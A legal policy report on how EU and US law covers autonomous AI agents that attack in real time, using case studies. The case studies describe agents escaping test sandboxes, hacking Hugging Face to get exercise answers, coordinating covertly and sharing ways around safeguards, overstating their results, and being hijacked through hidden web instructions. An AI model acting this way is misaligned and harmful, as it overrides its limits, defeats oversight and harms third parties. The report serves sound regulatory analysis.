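# What AI laws and standards cover, and do not cover, when autonomous AI agents attack in real time

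## What a real-time autonomous threat is, and which rules might apply to it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and uses software tools to carry them out, with little human involvement in each step. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and test the security of computer networks. An agent that can do such work can also break into computer systems, and in 2026 several did, some during tests at the companies that built them. Lawyers disagree about which laws apply to such an attack, especially in the minutes or hours while it is still running. Legislators wrote most of the laws in question before capable agents existed, with human attackers or finished products in mind.

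### Agents and runtime

An AI agent works towards a goal in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model (the kind of AI that produces text) writes a plan, selects a tool such as a web browser or a database query, uses it, evaluates the result and decides on the next step. Agents can chain dozens of actions this way without human input. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need a person to confirm every action to agents that need no confirmation. It treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. With tools, an agent can send an email, make a payment, delete a file or log in to somebody else's server.

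Runtime is the period when a system is operating, as opposed to when people design, test or approve it. The distinction matters less for conventional software, because a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps and a tester can check it, whereas an agent's sequence is determined only as it works. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. It may read the customer database, open the financial records, collect competitors' figures from the web and email the result. On another day it may take a different route to the same report. Steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. Reading a confidential database and emailing an outsider are both routine, but an agent that reads the database and then emails an outsider may have leaked the data.

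A real-time autonomous threat is harm that an AI agent causes by its own chain of actions, faster than people ordinarily review them. A criminal who gets malicious code from a chatbot and launches it by hand falls outside this definition, because the actions are the criminal's own. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, or about one every ten seconds. No single reviewer could have approved those one by one. Human approval can also fail at much lower speeds. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents produces more requests than humans can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve them without proper review. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that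 when nobody has to approve each step, an agent may retrieve passwords or run code before any reviewer intervenes.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Lawyers similarly distinguish a model, the trained component that produces text and plans, from a system, the complete working product with its tools and interface. An agent is a system in this sense.

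The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains duties for both and assigns them by role. The two roles that matter most here are provider and deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

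A company that trains a language model is a model provider, a software firm that builds a booking agent on that model is a system provider, and a travel agency that uses the agent is a deployer. One company can hold all three roles, as an AI laboratory does when it builds agents on its own models and uses them itself. A person who runs an agent for personal purposes is not a deployer, even if the agent causes serious damage.

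This division of labour causes trouble during an attack because the party with the relevant knowledge may not be the one that controls the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers have a better view of how people use the agent. In the example, the travel agency may be the only party that can switch the agent off quickly, but it may also be the least able to recognise the need to do so.

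### Who intended the harm

Attacks by agents fall into three kinds, depending on who, if anyone, meant the harm to happen.

In directed misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to do harm, such as when a criminal instructs an agent to break into a hospital's billing system and copy the patient files. Ordinary criminal law can deal with this person, who intended the harm, if the police can find them. The open question is how hard the companies whose products the criminal used had to try to prevent it. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that under the Act only model providers must address the risk of misuse, while providers of agents face only general cybersecurity requirements.

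In hijacking, an outsider takes over someone else's agent, usually through instructions hidden in what the agent reads. For example, a travel agency's booking agent might open a hotel's web page, find invisible text telling it to send the agency's passwords to a stranger, and do so. NIST's *Technical Blog* explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, so an attacker can disguise a command as data. In tests on a model from October 2024, US government researchers and British colleagues raised the success rate of such attacks from 11% to 81% by designing new ones against that model. Hijacking also has a culprit, but the agent's owner is both a victim and the source of harm to others. The legal question becomes whether the provider and the deployer secured the agent well enough.

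In an uninstructed attack, an agent attacks a third party although nobody told it to. For example, a shop asks its agent to compare competitors' prices, and the agent guesses the password to a rival's server and copies the unpublished price list. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human wanted the attack, which is not true here. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly notes in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that Britain's Computer Misuse Act does not expressly deal with an attack that the human operator never intended. Claims for compensation look easier to bring. An agent is not a legal person, so any civil liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it.

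NIST divides the field in much the same way. Its request for information covers both attacks on agents and security threats from uncompromised models, such as those that pursue the wrong objective. It expressly excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate guidelines for developers.

It is not always clear whether an attack was instructed. Companies test agents by telling them to attack a mock target, sometimes with safeguards switched off. If an agent leaves the test and attacks a real company, it was told to hack, but not to hack that company. This report calls an attack instructed only if someone intended to harm that victim, so this one counts as uninstructed. A prosecutor might still call the people who ran the test reckless.

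Any rule that depends on intent is also hard to apply in practice. A company under attack will often be unable to tell which kind of attack it faces, since the intrusion can look the same whether a criminal, a hidden instruction or the agent's own plan set it off. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that agents often carry no external marker showing whose they are, or even that they are agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Intent may be the right test for punishment, but it is close to useless as a trigger for stopping an attack, because investigators will usually establish it only afterwards.

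### Four points at which a rule can act

A rule can apply before release, by requiring a company to test a product, assess its risks or obtain a certificate. It can apply during operation, by requiring someone to monitor an agent, restrict what it can access or halt it. After an incident, a rule can require a report, an investigation or the withdrawal of the product. It can also govern how courts and regulators assign blame and impose punishment, fines or damages.

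In this report, a law covers an attack in real time if it requires anyone to monitor an agent as it acts, or gives anyone the power to stop it before the harm is complete. Rules that apply at other stages can still affect a running attack indirectly. A design rule can require a provider to build in the stop button that someone later presses. A short reporting deadline can alert other victims if the attack lasts for days, and the prospect of paying damages can persuade a company to monitor its agents even when no statute requires it.

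Some legal terms suggest faster action than they require. The AI Act defines "post-market monitoring" as the activities by which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for immediate correction. This definition does not on its face require anyone to watch agents in real time. A provider that reviewed its agents' records once a month might satisfy it, even if an agent started guessing passwords between reviews.

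### The rules in question

The table sets out the regimes that might apply. The last column gives the points at which each of them mainly acts.

| Regime | Whom it binds | Binding? | Where it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | Yes, but duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028 | Before release, with some duties during operation and after incidents |
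| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers that sign it | No, but following it helps a provider to show compliance with the Act | Before release, during operation and after incidents |
| NIST frameworks | Nobody; any organisation may adopt them | No | Before release and during operation |
| US state laws on frontier AI (California, New York, Illinois) | Developers of the most capable models | Yes | Before release and after incidents |
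| Cybersecurity law, such as the EU's NIS2 Directive and Cyber Resilience Act | Operators of important services; makers of digital products | Yes | Before release, during operation and after incidents |
| Criminal law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Any person | Yes | Assigning blame |
| Liability law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and others answerable for the harm | Yes | Assigning blame |

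All of these regimes apply to people and organisations, not to the agent itself. Their reach is limited more by subject matter than by geography. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, including American laboratories. However, it does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Csernatoni and Pawlak expect some of the most consequential attacking agents to emerge there. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the US state laws require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and many dangerous break-ins fall below that threshold.

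### Can existing law follow a running agent?

Some argue that existing law is technology-neutral and already covers agents. The AI Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues think legislators left the term out deliberately, describing what an AI system does so that they would not have to rewrite the definition for every new design. Agents fit every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment and can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's official guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, takes the same position and adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as a systemic-risk model. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*,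 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, put agents "mainly" under the rules for general-purpose AI systems.

American lawyers make a parallel argument about hacking law. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through a network and did damage without further direction from him. By that reasoning, an agent's independence need not protect a company from liability. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) attributes to a federal appeals court the similar view that an agent cannot violate hacking law, but the person using it might. However, Morris released his program on purpose, so the precedent fits less well when an agent escapes from a company's test. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), legal experts say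 that criminal investigators would face an extremely high burden in such cases.

Others argue that lawmakers wrote these rules for fixed products, and that the rules cannot keep up with an agent as it runs. Gardhouse and colleagues identify three unstated assumptions behind the AI Act: that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides clearly among the people involved. Agents make all three less reliable. A certificate describes how a system behaved when tested, but an agent then acquires new tools, reads hostile web pages and may become less safe. Gardhouse and Oueslati also doubt the Act's provision for a stop button, since an agent may have taken irreversible steps before anyone presses it and may have no safe state to return to.

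These positions are closer than they sound. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, and the Commission describes its own thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The remaining dispute is over whether the Act's duties accomplish anything once an agent is running. Nannini and colleagues, who are firm that the Act covers agents, conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet its essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Read literally, that conclusion would keep such agents off the market. This is strong coverage, but it applies before release and offers little help against an agent already inside somebody's network.

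There is sharper disagreement over whether the Act covers agents that no company has yet released. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still in testing. The question now arises in a real case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their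 agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

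## The incidents used as test cases

The sections below apply each law to the same four cases. Two are real attacks, one is a demonstration staged by security researchers, and one is invented. Together they cover directed misuse, hijacking and uninstructed attacks. They also differ in whether anyone besides the attacker could see what the agent was doing. The main sources on the two real attacks are the companies whose models caused the damage, so some details may be unreliable.

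### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the agent to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful of them.

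People chose the targets, built software to direct the agent and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, used them to get in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Anthropic's full report gives timings for two examples. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

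Anthropic inferred the agent's 80 to 90% share of the tactical work largely from the pace and volume of requests. This share is a poor measure of who made the decisions, because people approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. The agent also often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or "secrets" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of autumn 2025.

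The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic has not published the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the agent ran before it was detected. During a ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the first detection.

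Of the four cases, this one offered the best chance of stopping an attack in progress, because the provider could see the agent's activity and cut it off. But the provider banned accounts one by one over ten days, so some of them may have kept working well after the first alarm.

### The Antigravity demonstration

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a programming environment in which agents write code, run it and browse the web. The same month, the security firm PromptArmor published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a demonstration that a web page could make the agent leak its user's data. In it, a programmer asks the agent for help connecting two pieces of software and points it to an online guide. The guide contains instructions that the programmer would not notice but the agent reads. The agent follows the instructions, collecting login credentials and code excerpts from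 the programmer's project and sending them to an address an attacker controls.

Humans do very little in this case. The user gives one harmless instruction, and the attacker writes the page in advance and does nothing while the agent works. In the espionage case, by contrast, an operator returned every few hours to approve the next step.

PromptArmor did not report the problem privately to Google before publishing, on the ground that Google had already warned users about this type of data theft. The attack was staged, so no real victim lost anything, and it does not show how often the same trick would work on other users. The NIST tests described earlier suggest that the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Using the incident as a test case therefore requires assuming that a criminal wrote the page and that the user was a programmer at a company, with customers' data in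 the project. The company is then the deployer and Google the provider, and either might have had the means to notice the attack.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where other organisations share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own.

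In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and, without being told to, broke in to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, adds that most of the agents already had the right answer by then. They wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

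The agents' written reasoning includes passages that would be damaging if a person had written them. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "potentially outside intended scope", then considered the goal anyway. A court looking for a guilty mind would find the closest equivalent in these records, which OpenAI analysed afterwards.

#### Ten weeks of warning signs

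The events leading up to the break-in began inside OpenAI in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in an internal software store. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that an internal team observed both kinds of behaviour at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

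They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, a Saturday. In under thirteen hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had also taken limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, early in the following week, when an AI-assisted detection system linked several suspicious signals. It removed the intruders, brought in outside specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials, found that they matched, and realised they were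 probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until nine days after the agents first ran commands on its servers.

The attack may have been slower than the figures from Cohen and colleagues suggest. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of one every 20 to 25 seconds. The attack lasted for days, long enough for people to have interrupted it if they had understood what they were seeing.

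The basic facts in OpenAI's account are solid, because Hugging Face described the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and its investigation independently found the address of an OpenAI server. The explanation of why earlier alerts led nowhere comes mostly from OpenAI itself, which concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that OpenAI constrained the groups' access, limited the length of their work and kept the final say over publication.

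### What else came to light

Before Hugging Face, the agents had already targeted DseWiki, a German programming wiki run by volunteers. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents there. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the agents used the wiki as a message board in May and June and shared ways around OpenAI's safeguards. The volunteers noticed the strange pages in June and started deleting them. One agent then worked out the order of the deletions and told the others where to find a backup. Nobody looked into whose agents they were until late August. OpenAI did not say it was investigating until after the researchers had published, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. A wiki invites edits from strangers,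 so it is not clear that the agents broke into anything.

The second discovery looks more like an attack. RubyGems is a public library from which programmers download packages of code. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, report that agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw, but the researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded. Smaller batches of packages followed later in May and on 18 June.

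Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as the author, but anyone could have used that label. Kitts and colleagues had access only to the public packages, not to OpenAI's internal records. Their stronger evidence is that the agents' tasks overlapped heavily with those on the German wiki. If they are right, OpenAI's August timeline seems inconsistent with the packages, since it dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, two weeks after they appeared. The agents may have had permitted web access before then, as some training runs did, or the timeline may be incomplete.

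RubyGems could not have known any of this in May. It described the traffic as an attempt to overwhelm its service, and a member of its security team called it a "major malicious attack". Security companies named the supposed campaign but were puzzled by its purpose, because the packages were collecting public information from British local government websites. Nobody publicly suggested until four months later that there might have been no attacker in the usual sense.

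On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the Commission's credentials and no sign of a compromise there. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) reports a more serious incident, an attempt to hack an Education Department website.

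Other developers have had similar trouble. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in early August that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and breached other organisations. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude hacked third parties' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. These disclosures make it hard to blame the problem only on one company's badly built test environment. Far less detail is public about these incidents than about the Hugging Face break-in, so this report uses the break-in as its test case for uninstructed attacks. It uses the wiki and RubyGems incidents more narrowly, to examine disclosure, because OpenAI disclosed neither until outsiders had found it and probably had no legal duty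 to disclose them.

### An attack that no developer can see

In the first three cases, a company ran the model on machines it controlled, so it had records to search and could, at least in principle, switch the model off. In the fourth case, no company is in that position.

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, in the EU and elsewhere. A criminal downloads it, removes its safeguards and runs it on privately owned machines. One evening, the criminal instructs it to break into a hospital in the EU and copy the patient files. The agent works alone for six hours, and the hospital's staff discover the theft in the morning. The company has no account to ban and no logs to read. It learns of the attack from the news and may never find out that its model was involved.

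The intent is the same as in the espionage case, so any difference in how the law treats the two should come from the absence of a provider who can see the activity and intervene. The case is invented, but Hugging Face was briefly in much the same position as the hospital. When it published its disclosure, it could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with the safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure. It was glad that this kept the data in-house, and a criminal would value the same privacy.

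The case requires only a model that is better than a particular hospital's defences, not the best model available. Even so, freely available models may not be good enough for a six-hour unsupervised break-in. In August, OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those in the Hugging Face incident, though this is a forecast by a competitor.

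### What agents could do by December 2026

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the best recent measure of how hard a target an agent can break into alone. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been through review and had no deliberately planted way in. The agents therefore had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

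OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute's own post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168 and reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Yet agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the real break-in at Hugging Face, though in a smaller role than the prototype, so a model that fails the institute's hardest test can evidently still do harm.

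The result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product, because the institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. A setup error also gave the agents a head start, and although Zero Energy's network was hardened, no security team was defending it. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that Claude Mythos Preview, which earlier in 2026 became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, struggled against a hardened network that also had active defences. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

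Five hours is too short for an authority that learns of attacks days later to intervene, but it is long enough for a person to use a shutdown control, provided that one exists and someone is monitoring. The same was true of the thirteen hours at Hugging Face. The table lists the names that later sections use for the cases.

| Case | Kind | Dates and duration | Human involvement | Who noticed | Who was told, and when |
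|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage case | Directed misuse | Detected mid-September 2025; start date unpublished | People chose targets and approved four to six critical steps per campaign; the AI did 80–90% of the work | Anthropic, the provider | Affected organisations and authorities during a ten-day investigation; the public on 13 November 2025 |
| Antigravity case | Hijacking (a demonstration) | November 2025; a single session | The user gave one harmless instruction; the attacker prepared a web page beforehand | Nobody outside the demonstration | The public, including Google, on publication |
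| Hugging Face case | Uninstructed attack | Hugging Face compromised 11–13 July 2026; related activity at OpenAI from May to 19 July | OpenAI staff started a test; nobody directed the attack | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July; Hugging Face learned the source on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Open-weight case | Directed misuse (invented) | Six hours in one night | A criminal gave one instruction | The hospital, the next morning | Nobody, until the hospital reports it |

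## When an agent counts as a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Providers of other agents must still obey the Act's bans and some transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, but these do little against a break-in. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and apps that generate fake nude images, but hacking is not on the list. Apart from its separate rules for model makers, the Act therefore requires someone to watch or stop a running agent only if that agent is high-risk.

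### The two tests

The first test, in Article 3(1), is whether the agent is an AI system. Agents generally pass it, as the European Commission accepts, so whether they count as high-risk usually depends on the second test.

Under that test, in Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system counts if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive,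 and even within the eight areas only the named uses count. The list does not include writing software, browsing the web or testing networks for weaknesses.

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. The provider classifies the system itself before release, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. Under the draft guidelines, adding a human supervisor does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking. An agent with administrator access to a company's servers is usually not high-risk, although it could do far more damage in an attack.

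Nannini and colleagues reach similar results in their survey of common agent types. Recruitment agents are high-risk, and accounting agents become so if they assess a person's creditworthiness. Nothing about coding agents triggers the high-risk classification, although they run code and change and deploy software. According to the survey, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But the standard supports requirements that an ordinary coding agent does not have to meet.

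Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if it only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment, improves finished human work or looks for patterns in past decisions, unless the system profiles people. The draft guidelines make this exemption largely unavailable to agents. Under them, if several components act together for a high-risk purpose, the provider must assess them as one system, so it cannot divide a recruitment agent into small modules and exempt each of them.

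The critical infrastructure category, which looks the most likely to cover dangerous agents, includes only AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a "narrow gateway". The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. An agent used only to defend a power company's network is therefore not high-risk on this ground.

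In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adjusted this boundary. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety do. An agent that adjusts pressure in a gas network could qualify. One that maintains the gas company's billing software probably would not, even if a hijacker could use it to reach the pressure controls.

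### Broad marketing and disclaimers

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may advertise them for almost anything. The European Commission proposes in its draft that a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion.

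Under the draft, an agent would be high-risk if a company sold it for all kinds of office work and released a video of it shortlisting job applicants, even if the company's terms forbade recruitment. The same agent would not be high-risk if the company sold it only for programming and every document reflected that.

DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be demanding for providers. The presumption could bring many more browsing and office agents under the Act's runtime duties than Annex III alone would suggest. But because it depends on sales material, a provider could leave the high-risk class by rewriting its brochures and terms consistently, without changing what the agent can access or do.

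Under Article 25, a deployer that changes an agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. For example, a travel agency that uses its AI booking agent to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but under the Omnibus it owes no such help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency could then be responsible for a system it does not understand well enough to control.

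The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and still called them a draft on its help pages in late October. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Even the final version will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. For now, the provider of a general-purpose agent cannot be sure whether the agent counts as high-risk.

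### What the duties require while an agent runs

Six articles of the Act contain duties that matter while a high-risk agent is operating. A recruitment agent is a useful test case because it is clearly high-risk. Suppose an employer uses one to read applications and rank the candidates, and hidden text in one CV makes the agent send the other applicants' files to a stranger.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and revise its analysis using information from actual use. Hidden instructions are a well-known risk, so the provider should have planned for them. But the article describes a recurring review, and a provider could complete every review on time without noticing an attack in progress.

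Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents for these logs only for certain biometric systems. It leaves open whether the recruitment agent's log must show every tool the agent used and every file it sent, which an investigator would need. It also does not require anyone to read the log while the agent is working.

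Article 14 comes closer to real-time control. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, notice anomalies, override its decisions and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The degree of oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. In the example, though, the agent might send the files within seconds, before anyone could halt it.

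Researchers also doubt that oversight works on agents at all, for reasons beyond Gardhouse and Oueslati's point that an agent may have no safe state to return to. Nannini and colleagues see a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful results, will produce agents that evade oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. A business that buys an agent to save staff time has little reason to pay someone to watch it constantly.

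Article 26 still requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

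Article 26 is the only one of the six articles that obliges anyone to stop a running agent, and because of it the Act does cover high-risk agents in real time, as defined at the outset. Its weakness is that it allows a slow response. It does not specify how closely the employer must watch the agent, so if the provider's instructions recommend a weekly check of the rankings, a weekly check might be enough. The employer also has no duty to suspend the agent until the employer notices a problem, and employers are often less able than providers to recognise an attack.

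Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which need not happen in real time. Where relevant, it covers how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider with hundreds of customers might discover a pattern of doctored CVs that no single employer could see. However, this monitoring is meant to check that the systems still comply with the Act, and Article 72 gives the provider no right to live access to an employer's agent. Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents, but only after they happen.

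### Attacks on the agent and attacks by the agent

The sixth article, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the most useful against hijacking. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The article lists corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The hidden text in the CV fits the third of these reasonably well. A system also has to detect and respond to attacks while it runs, although the provider must build in the means beforehand.

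The article fits less well when the agent is the attacker. Its list covers attacks on the agent's data, model and inputs, but leaves out harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a confidential database and then emailing an outsider. An agent can take such steps on its own initiative, without anyone corrupting its data, tampering with its model or feeding it a malicious input. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the Act for giving relatively little attention to malicious misuse. They also argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for whether an agent performs its tasks reliably, though robustness comes closest.

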